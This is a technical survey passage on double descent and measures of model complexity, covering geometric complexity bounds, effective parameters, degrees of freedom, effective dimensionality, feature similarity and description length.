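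The strength of the penalty also matters. *The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage, not Overfitting* (2025) analyses multilayer networks with a penalty on paths through their weights. It derives a peak for every choice of penalty under which its guarantees hold, but makes no such claim when the penalty is tuned separately at each width for the lowest error. An experiment that used one fixed strength for all widths could therefore show a peak even if the right amount of smoothing would remove it.

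A useful experiment would train CNNs or ResNet18s at closely spaced widths on both sides of the threshold, with 20% of the labels wrong and several penalty strengths at each width. It would need to report training accuracy on the wrong labels separately, along with test error, test loss and a scale-free measure of slope. If the peak vanished while the networks still fitted the wrong labels, that would be good evidence that variability matters.

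Cost is a plausible reason why this is missing, but there is a cheaper way to apply the penalty. Computing the exact slopes of ten logits takes ten backward passes through the network. Instead, we can draw a random vector $v$ of length one with $k$ entries, one per logit, and use

$$\mathbb{E}_v\big[k\,\|v^{\top}\nabla_x f(x)\|^2\big]=\|\nabla_x f(x)\|_F^2.$$

A random projection estimates the penalty with one backward pass, and the estimate is correct on average. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* reports practically no difference in test accuracy or stability between using this estimate and calculating the penalty exactly.

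### What else could drive both

In linear regression, noise in the fitted weights adds the same term to both variability and test error, and neither quantity causes the other.

Wrong labels can play a similar role in networks. In their study of linear regions, Gamba and colleagues plotted test error against absolute deviation for all the networks they had trained, and found that deviation predicted the error better than the number of linear regions did. But the networks were trained with different numbers of wrong labels. Wrong labels raise test error, and a network that fits them has to learn a more complicated function, so deviation and test error would be correlated even if deviation had no effect of its own.

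Width sweeps avoid this by keeping the labels fixed, but changing the width also changes how fast a network fits its data, how far its weights move and how sharply the loss curves around the solution. The experiments on learning rate, batch size and adversarial initialisation keep the width fixed, but they too change more than the function's variability.

The corrupted-class experiment suggests a more specific third factor, how the network treats correctly labelled images. Gamba and colleagues observed that networks near the threshold fail to fit all the clean images smoothly, while larger networks succeed. Test error could fall because predictions around clean images improve, with the lower average slope as a by-product. A slope averaged over all training images combines what happens around correct and incorrect labels, which have opposite effects on test error. Reporting the slopes and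 test error separately for each group would distinguish these possibilities better than another overall average.

### A generalisation bound for geometric complexity

A theorem showing that any network with low variability on its inputs must have low test error could make some of these experiments unnecessary. Standard results don't show this. As *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes them, the usual bounds on the gap between test and training loss depend on the largest Lipschitz constant of any function in the family. This constant measures the complexity of the model, so it is the same for every function the model might learn.

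Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo aimed to replace it with the geometric complexity of the learned function. Take $n$ training examples and $k$ classes, and consider all functions whose geometric complexity over the data distribution is at most $a_1$ and whose average output has length at most $a_2$. Their theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every such function satisfies, for every margin $\gamma$,

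$$\text{test error}\;\le\;\widehat R_\gamma+\frac{36\,C\sqrt{k\pi}}{\gamma n}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},\qquad C=a_2+\sqrt{\frac{a_1\rho}{\delta}}.$$

Here $\widehat R_\gamma$ is the share of training examples that the function gets wrong or gets right by a margin of less than $\gamma$. The bound has a sensible form, because doubling all the logits doubles both $C$ and $\gamma$, leaving their ratio unchanged. It also has no explicit dependence on width or depth.

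The main assumption is that the inputs satisfy a Poincaré inequality with constant $\rho$. This means that for every function $u$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(u)\le\rho\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla u\|^2,$$

so a function can't vary much across the data without having slopes somewhere on the data. A standard normal distribution satisfies it with $\rho=1$. It fails for data in separate clusters, since a function can be flat on each cluster and still take different values on them. Munn and colleagues argue that most image distributions are connected because one image can morph smoothly into another. Connection is necessary but not sufficient, and the constant may be very large. It is at least the variance of the data along its most variable direction, which is high for photographs because neighbouring pixels vary together.

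The bound also uses slopes over the whole data distribution, which can't be measured exactly. Munn and colleagues show that the average over a sample is close to the average over the distribution for functions with a bounded Lipschitz constant. But their argument assumes the function was chosen before the sample was seen, so it doesn't apply to a network trained on the same points.

They say their constants are not sharp but not gross overestimates either. They leave open whether the bound is vacuous for real networks, meaning so large that it permits any error rate. With 50,000 examples, ten classes, $\rho=1$, $a_2=0$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound's middle term is about $0.018\sqrt{a_1}/\gamma$ and its last term is 0.018. If the typical slope equals the margin, the bound allows a gap of under 4 percentage points, which would be very tight.

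The theorem's bound on test error is too low to be correct, as a counterexample shows. Suppose there are 50,000 training examples, each with 100 independent standard normal inputs and a label chosen by a coin flip. Let the function be zero except within distance 1 of a training point, where it forms a cone that peaks at $+2$ or $-2$, depending on the point's label. This function fits every training label with a margin of at least 1. A new input lands inside a cone with probability below $10^{-70}$, so the function's geometric complexity over the distribution and its average output are both practically zero. The two-class version of the theorem then limits the test error to about 1.8%. But because the labels are coin flips, no function can have a test error below 50%.

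The mistake appears to be in how the proof counts functions. It counts the small intervals needed to cover the possible values of a single output, but the standard argument it relies on requires a count for the whole list of outputs on all $n$ training examples, which can be exponentially larger. The counterexample closely resembles the almost flat functions that fit the training data exactly, which Bubeck and Sellke had already described.

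Low geometric complexity therefore doesn't guarantee low test error by itself, even for inputs that satisfy the Poincaré inequality. A valid bound would also have to exclude functions such as the cones, either by limiting what the architecture can represent or by showing that training doesn't find them. The cones don't affect the paper's measurements, in which geometric complexity grows with the generalisation gap during training.

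## Counting the effective number of parameters

Geometric complexity and the other slope measures capture how a learned function responds to changes in its input. Statisticians have long measured complexity by how strongly a model's predictions respond to its training labels, which they call the effective number of parameters. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, extended this measure to new inputs. They report that several double descent curves become U-shaped when test error is plotted against it.

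### Predictions as weighted sums of labels

A smoother is a model whose prediction at an input $x$ is a weighted sum of the training labels:

$$\hat f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i(x)\,y_i.$$

A nearest-neighbour model, for instance, averages the labels of the $k$ training examples closest to $x$, so those examples have weight $1/k$ and the rest have weight zero. A regression tree divides the input space into boxes, called leaves, and predicts the average label in the leaf that contains $x$. A random forest averages many trees, so its weights are the averages of the trees' weights. The minimum-norm solution in linear regression predicts $x^{\top}X^+y$, so its weights are the entries of $x^{\top}X^+$, which can be negative. Curth and colleagues also derive the weights for gradient boosting, which adds small trees one at a time and fits each to the remaining errors.

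Suppose each label contains independent noise of variance $s^2$, and the weights don't depend on the labels. The prediction at $x$ then has variance $s^2\|a(x)\|^2$, where $\|a(x)\|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. This variance is $s^2$ for a model that copies the nearest label and $s^2/25$ for one that averages the labels of 25 neighbours.

### Training inputs and new inputs

The classical effective number of parameters adds up the squared weights at the training inputs:

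$$p_{\text{train}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|a(x_i)\|^2.$$

For ordinary least squares with $p<n$ inputs, this sum is $p$, the number of parameters. For $k$ nearest neighbours it is $n/k$.

Statisticians also define the effective number of parameters as the trace of $A$ or the trace of $2A-AA^{\top}$, where $A$ is the matrix whose rows are the weight vectors $a(x_i)$. All three definitions agree for least squares but not in general. A direction that ridge regression shrinks by half contributes 0.25 to $p_{\text{train}}$, 0.5 to the trace of $A$, and 0.75 to the trace of $2A-AA^{\top}$. Curth and colleagues chose $p_{\text{train}}$ because the other two depend on how much a label affects its own prediction, an effect that has no counterpart at a new input.

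The classical count cannot distinguish between models beyond the interpolation threshold. If a linear smoother fits any set of labels exactly, its prediction at each training point must give weight 1 to that point's own label and 0 to the others, so $p_{\text{train}}=n$ however smooth or irregular the function is between the training points.

This also suggests one reason statisticians did not notice the second descent earlier. They often studied settings with fixed inputs, such as agricultural trials, and measured error on fresh labels at the same inputs. All models that fit the training labels exactly make the same predictions at those inputs, so adding parameters to such a model can't reduce its error.

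Curth and colleagues therefore take the average over $m$ new inputs $x'_1,\dots,x'_m$ and multiply by $n$:

$$p_{\text{new}}=\frac{n}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\|a(x'_j)\|^2.$$

Computing $p_{\text{new}}$ requires no labels for the new inputs. If the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, as in a forest, $p_{\text{new}}$ lies between 1 and $n$, and $n/p_{\text{new}}$ is an effective number of neighbours. In linear regression, $p_{\text{new}}$ has no upper limit.

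### Trees and boosting

Belkin and colleagues' original evidence for double descent included trees and boosting. Curth and colleagues argue that these experiments add parameters first in one way and then in another, and that the peak occurs at the switch.

In the tree experiment, Belkin and colleagues first let a single tree grow more leaves. A tree can't have more leaves than training examples, and it stops growing sooner if the examples in each leaf already share a label. To add more parameters, they averaged increasing numbers of fully grown trees. The horizontal axis shows the total number of leaves, but that number increases at first because the tree gets deeper and later because the forest gets larger.

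Curth and colleagues repeated the experiment on 10,000 MNIST digits, varying the number of leaves per tree and the number of trees separately. With the number of trees fixed, test error was U-shaped or L-shaped as the trees gained leaves. With the number of leaves fixed, adding trees only lowered the error. Double descent appeared only when they grew a single tree to full size and then added more trees. When they started adding trees before the first tree reached full size, the peak moved, and they could also remove it.

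Boosting gave the same result. Belkin and colleagues had added ten-leaf trees until the training error was close to zero, and then averaged several independently boosted models. Test error was U-shaped or L-shaped in the number of boosting rounds and fell as the number of models increased.

This is a strong objection to the tree and boosting evidence. Anyone can produce a peak by making one change that raises the error and then another that lowers it, and the position of the peak depends on when they switch. *Evaluating Double Descent in Machine Learning* (2025) examines the argument by using trees and boosting to predict from genomic data whether bacteria resist the antibiotic isoniazid. It suggests that the double descent curve may come from merging two kinds of behaviour on one axis.

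Belkin and colleagues made a similar switch in one of the original neural-network experiments, where at the threshold they changed how they initialised the networks. Allerbo and Schön repeated the MNIST version in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* and found that the second descent began exactly where the initialisation changed. But on CIFAR images they used random initialisation at every width and still saw double descent, so the switch can't be the whole explanation for networks.

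### Minimum-norm regression and principal components

Random-feature regression is a harder case for this argument because the experimenter only ever adds features. Curth and colleagues found a switch inside the minimum-norm solution. They prove that, with more features than examples, it makes exactly the same predictions as this procedure:

1. Find the $n$ directions in feature space that the training inputs span, without using the labels.
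2. Describe every input by its $n$ coordinates along those directions.
3. Fit the labels by ordinary least squares on the $n$ coordinates.

Substituting the singular value decomposition $X=U\Sigma V^{\top}$ into the minimum-norm formula shows that the prediction depends on $x$ only through $V^{\top}x$. If the features have mean zero, the columns of $V$ are the principal components, the directions of greatest variation in the data. The model is therefore principal-component regression that keeps every component. Past the interpolation threshold, it always fits $n$ coefficients, and adding features changes only the directions.

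This gives two quantities to vary, the number of components $k$ in the fit and the number of excess features, which affect only the directions. In the standard experiment, $k$ grows until it reaches $n$, and then only the excess grows. Curth and colleagues varied the two separately, again on 10,000 MNIST digits. Error was U-shaped in $k$ for a fixed excess, and it fell as the excess grew for a fixed $k$.

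They could also place the peak where they wanted. Stopping the growth of $k$ earlier and then adding excess features moved the peak or removed it. Switching back and forth several times produced several peaks, including some where the total number of features was greater than $n$. Some of these curves had a second descent even though the models never fitted their training data exactly.

Excess features help because they make the fit better conditioned. In the MNIST experiment, the $k$-th singular value of the feature matrix grew substantially as the number of raw features increased, especially for large $k$. Small singular values turn label noise into large weights, which also causes the peak in linear regression.

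The two-axes argument is weaker here than for trees. When someone adds features to a minimum-norm regression, the training rule switches at $p=n$ without any decision on their part, because least squares has no more coefficients to fit. The moved peaks come from a different procedure, which keeps only some of the components. These peaks show that a second descent doesn't require interpolation, but the ordinary procedure still has its peak at the interpolation threshold.

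### Test error against effective parameters

In all three experiments, $p_{\text{new}}$ increased when parameters were added in the first way and decreased when they were added in the second. A simplified forest shows why. Suppose a full-size tree trained on 10,000 digits has one example in each leaf. Each prediction copies one label, so $\|a(x)\|^2=1$ and $p_{\text{new}}=10{,}000$. If we average 20 such trees and each copies a different label, the squared weights add up to $20\times(1/20)^2=1/20$, and $p_{\text{new}}$ falls to 500.

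Curth and colleagues then plotted test error against $p_{\text{new}}$ for the task of separating zeros from the other digits. The points from the second descent, which had formed a separate branch, moved back to lower values of $p_{\text{new}}$, and the double descent shape disappeared for trees, boosting and random features. As the trees gained leaves, test error traced a separate U-shaped curve for each forest size. The curves for larger forests were lower, flatter and further to the left.

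In another test, they trained boosted trees with six tree sizes and seven learning rates, and kept only the settings that fit the training data with a squared error below 0.0001. Among these, settings with a lower $p_{\text{new}}$ had lower test error. They call this evidence anecdotal, but it is useful because the models differ in more than size and $p_{\text{new}}$ uses no test labels.

### When the curves fold

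For linear regression with independent normal inputs, the average of $\|a(x)\|^2$ at a new input is the noise term from the earlier test-error formulas, divided by $s^2$. Multiplying by $n$ gives

$$p_{\text{new}}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{np}{n-p-1} & p<n-1,\\[2ex] \dfrac{n^2}{p-n-1} & p>n+1.\end{cases}$$

The table applies this to 100 examples, with the same signal strength $r^2=1$ and noise variance $s^2=0.25$ as before.

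| Raw parameters | $p_{\text{train}}$ | $p_{\text{new}}$ | Signal lost | Noise | Excess test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 102 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 200 | 100 | 101 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 11 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

The model with 50 parameters has 102 effective parameters on new inputs, so the effective count no longer matches the raw count, even for ordinary least squares. The two counts roughly agree only when $p$ is much smaller than $n$. With 10 parameters, for example, $p_{\text{new}}$ is about 11.

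The models with 50 and 200 parameters have almost the same $p_{\text{new}}$, but the larger one has nearly three times the excess error. The general formula for a linear smoother explains the difference. For fixed training inputs, the expected test loss is

$$s^2+\text{squared bias}+\frac{s^2}{n}\,p_{\text{new}}.$$

The bias at a new input is the gap between the true value there and the weighted sum of the true values at the training inputs. Two models with the same $p_{\text{new}}$ have the same test loss only if their squared biases, averaged over new inputs, are also the same. The fold is exact only if $p_{\text{new}}$ determines the bias, which its definition does not guarantee. In the table, the model with 200 parameters has lost half the signal, while the model with 50 has lost none.

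If the bias is zero for every model, test loss must be linear in $p_{\text{new}}$. Near the interpolation threshold, the points must lie close to a line even if the bias isn't zero, as long as the labels are noisy and the noise term is much larger than the bias. The peak therefore folds onto a single curve almost automatically, and the real test is whether models far from the threshold fall on the same curve. In the MNIST experiments they did so approximately, probably because extra random features or trees didn't increase the bias as extra inputs do in the table.

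### Comparison with function variability

In linear regression with equal-variance inputs, excess test error and function variability both contain the noise term $s^2p_{\text{new}}/n$. The effective number of parameters isolates this term.

The effective number of parameters also avoids one weakness of the slope measures, which is that they depend on the scale of the inputs. Rescaling the inputs doesn't change the predictions of ordinary least squares, so the effective number doesn't change either.

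However, $p_{\text{new}}$ isn't a property of the learned function alone. If every training label is zero, least squares learns the zero function, which has zero geometric complexity. But with 50 inputs and 100 examples, $p_{\text{new}}$ is still 102, because the weights that each prediction puts on the training labels don't depend on the labels' values. $p_{\text{new}}$ measures how strongly predictions at typical inputs respond to the training labels. This is narrower than model complexity, because it depends on the solution that training selects, but it isn't function complexity in the sense of geometric complexity or mean dimension.

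### Whether the measure is circular

Allerbo and Schön, who propose a measure based on the similarity of a model's features, object that $p_{\text{new}}$ is implicitly defined by test error. If so, plotting test error against it could never show double descent, and the U-shape would be no discovery. They support this with an identity. If the training and test labels are all independent normal noise with variance $\sigma_y^2$, the expected test error of a linear smoother is

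$$\sigma_y^2\left(1+\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{n}\right).$$

Equivalently, $p_{\text{new}}$ is $n$ times the prediction variance divided by the noise variance.

The identity is correct, but it assumes labels with no signal. With signal, test error also includes the squared bias, which $p_{\text{new}}$ leaves out. In the table, two models with the same $p_{\text{new}}$ have very different errors. A large $p_{\text{new}}$ can also occur with zero excess error. If the labels are a noiseless linear function of 90 inputs, 100 examples give a perfect fit, but $p_{\text{new}}$ is 1,000.

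The identity also predicts a straight line, but Curth and colleagues found a U. Models on the left side of the U have few effective parameters and high error, which must come mostly from bias. For trees and boosting, the identity doesn't hold exactly even for pure noise, because the labels determine where the trees split and so affect the weights.

The objection still partly holds. The peak in test error is usually a peak in variance, so a measure proportional to variance will remove the peak from almost any plot of test error against it. Its disappearance is therefore weak evidence that $p_{\text{new}}$ is the right notion of complexity. The measure is more useful as a diagnosis, because it identifies falling variance as a cause of the second descent without using test labels. But it doesn't explain why larger models have lower variance, which for random features depends on singular values.

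### Neural networks

A neural network isn't a smoother in any obvious way. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, found an approximation that lets them treat it as one. They write the trained network's prediction as its initial prediction plus the change made by each training step. If a step is small, the change is approximately the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights, multiplied by the change in the weights. With squared error and one output, the change in the weights is a weighted sum of the residuals, the labels minus the current predictions. Adding up all the steps gives

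$$\hat f(x)\approx\sum_i a_i(x)\,y_i+c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ comes from the network's predictions before training.

The weights on the training labels build up as a model trains. For example, suppose a model with one parameter $w$, starting at zero, is trained on one example with input 1 and label $y$, using a learning rate of 0.1. Then $w$ is $0.1y$ after one step and $0.19y$ after two. After $t$ steps it is $(1-0.9^t)y$, so the label's weight in the prediction at input 1 approaches 1 as the model fits the data.

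The approximation was very accurate for a three-layer network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits, provided the learning rate was small. Its error was orders of magnitude lower than that of a single linear approximation around the initial weights. But it requires computing the gradient for every training and test example at every step, which is probably impractical for very large networks.

Jeffares and colleagues used this measure to revisit double descent in networks with one hidden layer, trained to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. Test error followed a double descent curve as width grew. The effective number of parameters on training inputs rose with width throughout, while the number on test inputs fell past the interpolation threshold. Larger networks therefore memorised their training labels more completely while averaging over more labels when they classified new images.

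They found a similar split over training time in networks that show grokking, where test performance keeps improving long after the network fits its training data. In a polynomial regression task and in an MNIST network with unusually large initial weights, the late improvement coincided with a growing gap between the two counts. This favours the measure over the empirical Lipschitz constant, which rose throughout training even where test error fell again.

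These results show that $p_{\text{new}}$ tracks the second descent in small networks. Jeffares and colleagues don't test for folding, since they plot test error and effective parameters separately against width. Their double descent networks had one hidden layer and were trained on two classes with squared error, so $p_{\text{new}}$ remains untested on the deep classifiers in the slope experiments.

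The measure's interpretation is also less exact for networks than for linear regression. As a network learns features, its gradients depend on the labels, so changing one label would also change the weights $a_i(x)$. The squared length of the weight vector then no longer equals the variance due to label noise. This weakens the circularity objection for networks, but it removes the clearest reason to expect the measure to predict test error.

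### Degrees of freedom

Several groups have extended degrees of freedom, another name for the effective number of parameters, in other ways. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) starts from optimism, the gap between test error and training error. For fixed inputs, optimism equals $2s^2/n$ times the degrees of freedom by a classical theorem, so a model's degrees of freedom are the number of input variables that would give ordinary least squares the same optimism. The paper extends this comparison to new inputs, which gives a count for any prediction model, including those that aren't smoothers. One version of the count includes both bias and variance, and the other includes only variance.

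The variance version gives a different picture of the three models in the table. If the reference is least squares on $d$ independent normal inputs with pure-noise labels, its optimism is

$$s^2\left(\frac dn+\frac{d}{n-d-1}\right).$$

Matching this to each model gives 50 degrees of freedom for 50 parameters, about 58 for 200, and about 41 for 1,000. With infinitely many parameters the count is still about 38, whereas $p_{\text{new}}$ goes to zero. Optimism includes the training error, so a model that memorises noise has many degrees of freedom even if it predicts almost zero at new inputs.

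Patil and colleagues illustrate their approach with 100 examples, up to 300 features and a nonlinear target. Test error shows double descent. Past the threshold, the classical count stays at 100 while the variance version of the new count falls. The model with the lowest error has more features than examples but a fairly low complexity. *Asymptotic Optimism of Random-Design Linear and Kernel Regression Models* (2025) also treats optimism on random inputs as a measure of complexity and connects it to double descent.

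The circularity objection applies much more strongly to the version that includes bias. A model that fits its training data exactly has zero training error, so its optimism equals its test error. For these models, the degrees of freedom are test error on another scale, so a plot of one against the other must be a rising curve.

For neural networks, Gao and Jojic (2016), in *Degrees of Freedom in Deep Neural Networks*, linked degrees of freedom to optimism and estimated them by random sampling. On a simple XOR task, the estimate was below the number of parameters. Grant and Wu (2022), in *Predicting Generalization with Degrees of Freedom in Neural Networks*, proposed an estimate that takes less computation and depends on the whole training pipeline. They reported that it correlates with test performance in the double descent regime.

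Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, found that a network's degrees of freedom can be above or below its number of parameters. They measured degrees of freedom by how much the fitted values change when they flip some of the binary training labels and train again, using 200 examples whose labels had no relation to the inputs. A network with 10 hidden units and two binary inputs has 41 parameters but only 3.7 degrees of freedom. Two binary inputs have just four combinations, so the network can fit at most four separate values. With eight continuous inputs, a network with 101 parameters had 178 degrees of freedom, which a stronger weight penalty reduced to 116.

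All of these counts use fitted values at the training inputs. As networks approach an exact fit, the counts should approach the number of examples, so they can't distinguish between models beyond the interpolation threshold. The largest networks in the study had only 10 hidden units, and the study didn't test for double descent.

### Effective dimensionality

Wilson explains double descent with effective dimensionality, which counts the directions in parameter space that the training data determine well. Let $\mu_j$ be the eigenvalues of the Hessian of the training loss, and let $\alpha$ be the strength of a penalty on the weights. The effective dimensionality is

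$$\sum_j\frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j+\alpha}.$$

A direction counts as nearly one parameter when its curvature is much larger than $\alpha$, and as nearly zero when it is much smaller. With $\alpha=1$, eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 0.01 contribute 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01, for a total of 1.5 effective parameters.

In Wilson's account, effective dimensionality rises as models grow towards the threshold, because the extra parameters help to fit the data. Past the threshold, many parameter settings fit the data perfectly, so they all have the same training loss. As the model grows further, flat solutions take up more of the parameter space, so training is more likely to find one. Effective dimensionality and test loss then both fall. They move together only in this second phase, because during the first descent test loss falls while effective dimensionality rises.

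Curth and colleagues point out that this count can't explain double descent in linear regression. With no penalty, the count is the number of non-zero eigenvalues, which stays at $n$ once there are more parameters than examples. With a fixed penalty, the count can't fall as features are added, because adding a feature never lowers any of the non-zero eigenvalues. The Hessian of a squared-error loss in linear regression is also the same at every setting of the weights, so flatness can't distinguish between exact fits.

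The account is more plausible for deep networks, where curvature depends on which solution training finds. In support of it, Gamba and colleagues found that the trace of the Hessian peaked near the threshold and fell in wider networks. However, effective dimensionality has the same weaknesses as other curvature measures. Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can change the Hessian's eigenvalues, and therefore the effective dimensionality, without changing any prediction.

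## Measuring the model's features or its description length

Another proposed replacement for the parameter count compares the features that a model computes for different inputs. Others come from coding theory and Bayesian statistics, where a model is complex if it needs a long message to describe the data. None of them measures the slopes of the learned function or its response to the training labels.

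### Similarity between feature vectors

Allerbo and Schön proposed feature-similarity complexity in May 2026, in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*. One version of the paper calls it gradient alignment complexity. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the vector of features that a model computes from an input $x$. In linear regression these are the inputs themselves, and in a random-feature model they are the outputs of the random units. The complexity is

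$$\mathcal K=1-\mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\left[\left(\frac{\varphi(x)\cdot\varphi(x')}{\|\varphi(x)\|\,\|\varphi(x')\|}\right)^2\right],$$

where the average runs over pairs of different inputs. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors. Two vectors at 60 degrees have a cosine of 0.5, so they give $1-0.25=0.75$. Parallel vectors give 0 and perpendicular vectors give 1. If all feature vectors are nearly parallel, changing the model's weights moves all its predictions together, so the model has little freedom. If they are perpendicular, it can adjust each prediction separately.

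Estimating the measure takes only a modest sample of unlabelled inputs. Allerbo and Schön prove that the measure rises with the degree of a polynomial kernel and falls as a Gaussian kernel gets wider. For a $k$-nearest-neighbour model on $n$ examples, it equals $1-(k-1)/(n-1)$, so it falls from 1 to 0 as $k$ increases from 1 to $n$.

For linear regression with $d$ independent normal inputs, the average squared cosine is $1/d$, so the complexity is 0.9 with 10 inputs, 0.99 with 100 and 0.999 with 1,000. The complexity doesn't depend on the number of training examples $n$, but the interpolation threshold is at $d=n$, so the measure can't predict where the peak will be.

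A measure that rises whenever the parameter count rises also can't remove the peak, because the models keep the same order along the horizontal axis. Plotting test loss against it stretches some parts of the curve and squeezes others, but the loss still falls, rises and falls again.

Feature-similarity complexity also doesn't account for a ridge penalty when the features are fixed. The penalty changes only the weights, so the complexity is the same with and without it. But a well-chosen penalty removes the peak in linear and random-feature regression, so two models of equal complexity by this measure can have very different test losses near the threshold. Allerbo and Schön intend the measure to be unaffected by the penalty, because they want to measure model complexity and not function complexity.

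### Features that change during training

A neural network learns its features, so Allerbo and Schön use the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters, $\nabla_\theta f(x)$, as the feature vector. It has the same role as the inputs in linear regression, but it changes with the weights. If the network has several outputs, they concatenate the gradients into one vector.

They then average the complexity over training. If $L_t$ is the training loss after step $t$ and $\mathcal K_t$ is the complexity of the features at that step, the total is

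$$\frac{\sum_t \mathcal K_t\,\Delta L_t}{\sum_t \Delta L_t},\qquad \Delta L_t=\max(L_{t-1}-L_t,\,0).$$

The measure gives more weight to steps that lower the loss more. Allerbo and Schön justify this with an imagined model that uses simple features until its loss is almost zero, then complicated ones for the last small improvement. Without this weighting, the final features would make the whole model look complicated, even though the simple ones accounted for nearly all of the reduction in loss.

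The parameter gradients, unlike the learned function, depend on how a network divides the scale of its weights between layers. For example, a ReLU unit with input weights $(1,0)$ and output weight 1 has parameter gradients $(1,0,1)$ and $(1,1,1)$ at the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, which give a complexity of 0.33. Multiplying the input weights by ten and dividing the output weight by ten leaves every prediction the same but lowers the complexity to 0.0001.

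### The repeated experiments

Allerbo and Schön repeated the three main experiments of Belkin and colleagues, along with their network for telling cats from dogs, and added gradient boosting. They used 1,000 training examples (10,000 for the forests) and averaged over 10 random seeds (100 for the Fourier features).

| Model | Data | What grows | Feature-similarity complexity | Double descent against it? |
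|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Fourier features | MNIST | features | rises | yes |
| Random forest | MNIST | leaves, then trees | rises | yes |
| Network with one hidden layer | MNIST | hidden units | lower past the threshold | no |
| Network with one hidden layer | CIFAR-10, cats and dogs | hidden units | eventually falls | no |
| Gradient boosting | CIFAR-10, cats and dogs | tree depth | eventually falls | no |

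The results for the Fourier features and forests follow from the ordering argument, since the measure rises with size in both. The forest result conflicts with that of Curth and colleagues, whose effective number of parameters falls as trees are added, so double descent disappears. The two measures capture different effects of adding a tree. An extra tree lets the forest distinguish inputs that the other trees put in the same leaf, which makes the features less similar, but it also makes each prediction an average over more labels.

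The forest's second descent takes up very little of the new axis. If a tree spreads 10,000 digits evenly over 2,000 leaves, each digit shares a leaf with four others, and the complexity is already 0.9996. Adding more trees can raise it by at most 0.0004 in total.

In the networks and boosted trees, by contrast, measured complexity eventually falls as the models grow. Allerbo and Schön conclude that high-capacity models adapt to the data more easily, without becoming more complex than they need to be. The fall in complexity resembles the pattern in function variability, but the evidence comes from small models. The networks had a single hidden layer, and the images were only 8 by 8 pixels. Allerbo and Schön measured complexity on 20 training images, or 190 pairs, at every fifth epoch.

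### The switch of initialisation

In their MNIST experiment, Belkin and colleagues started networks below the threshold from the weights of smaller ones, and networks above it from random weights. They reused weights because small networks are sensitive to their starting point, and reuse ensures that the training loss falls as networks grow.

The step size schedule and the stopping rule also changed at the threshold. Below it, they cut the step size by 10% every 500 epochs and stopped training once the network classified every training image correctly. Larger networks trained for all 6,000 epochs at a fixed step size. A drop in test loss just past the threshold could therefore come from any of these changes.

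When Allerbo and Schön repeated the experiment, the second descent began at the switch between reused weights and random initialisation. The randomly initialised networks had lower feature-similarity complexity than those with reused weights. Allerbo and Schön suggest that double descent may be an artefact in this case.

A control in the original paper weakens this suggestion. Belkin and colleagues also trained the MNIST networks from random weights at every size. The results varied much more between runs and the training loss no longer fell steadily, but they describe double descent as "still clearly discernible". The switch therefore didn't create the peak, though it may have sharpened it and fixed its position.

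The CIFAR-10 result doesn't depend on the switch in initialization, because Allerbo and Schön, unlike Belkin and colleagues, started every network from random weights. Double descent disappeared only when they plotted the error against feature-similarity complexity. This result is therefore the stronger evidence that the measure has some use for networks.

### Whether the weighting produces the result

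Double descent disappears only for models whose features change during training. The averaging rule also matters only for these models, because with fixed features every $\mathcal K_t$ is the same and the weights cancel. The results so far therefore can't separate the effect of learned features from the effect of the averaging rule.

Allerbo and Schön found that, after an initial dip, complexity rises during training in networks with 20 hidden units, so the weighted average depends on how early the loss falls. This is a reason to suspect the rule. Suppose a narrow and a wide network both have features of complexity 0.5 early in training and 0.9 later. If the narrow network removes half its loss in each phase and the wide network removes 90% of its loss in the early phase, their totals are 0.7 and 0.54. The wide network scores lower only because it learned faster, and Gamba and colleagues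 found that wide networks do learn faster past the threshold.

Reusing weights could have a similar effect. A network that starts from a smaller trained network has a low loss from the beginning, so its average covers only the late phase, when features are more complicated. The average for a network that starts from random weights also includes the early phase, when features are simpler. This alone could make complexity fall at the switch from reused to random weights in the MNIST experiment.

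The rule also ignores increases in the loss but counts the recoveries. If the loss rises by 0.1 and falls back, and this happens ten times late in training, those recoveries count as much as a descent from 1 to 0. Networks with unstable training would look more complex as a result.

The result may still be right, since speed of learning may be part of what makes wide networks generalise. But explaining generalisation by the speed of learning is different from explaining it by the features learned. Plotting test error against the complexity of the final features, and against an unweighted average, would show which one is responsible. These plots would take little computation, since all of the published experiments together ran in under 100 minutes on a laptop.

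### Description length

Description length treats a probability model as a way to compress data. An ideal code uses $\log_2(1/q)$ bits for an outcome the model gives probability $q$, so an outcome with probability 1/8 takes three bits. Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle is to choose the model that gives the shortest total message. In the classical form, the message includes about $\tfrac12\log n$ for each parameter, so the complexity is again close to a parameter count.

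A later version of the principle measures complexity by adding up the best fit over every set of labels that could have occurred. This sum is infinite past the interpolation threshold, where a linear model has more inputs than examples and can fit every set of labels perfectly. Dwivedi, Singh and colleagues (2020) avoid this in *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models* by building their codes from ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. Their measure, MDL-COMP, is the smallest number of extra bits such a code needs compared with a code based on the true distribution.

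For independent normal inputs, MDL-COMP grows in proportion to the number of inputs $d$ while $d<n$, and only like $\log d$ when $d>n$. In general, it also depends on the singular values of the data matrix and the strength of the signal. But with normal inputs the measure never falls as $d$ grows, so by the ordering argument a plot of the minimum-norm solution's error against the measure must still have a peak.

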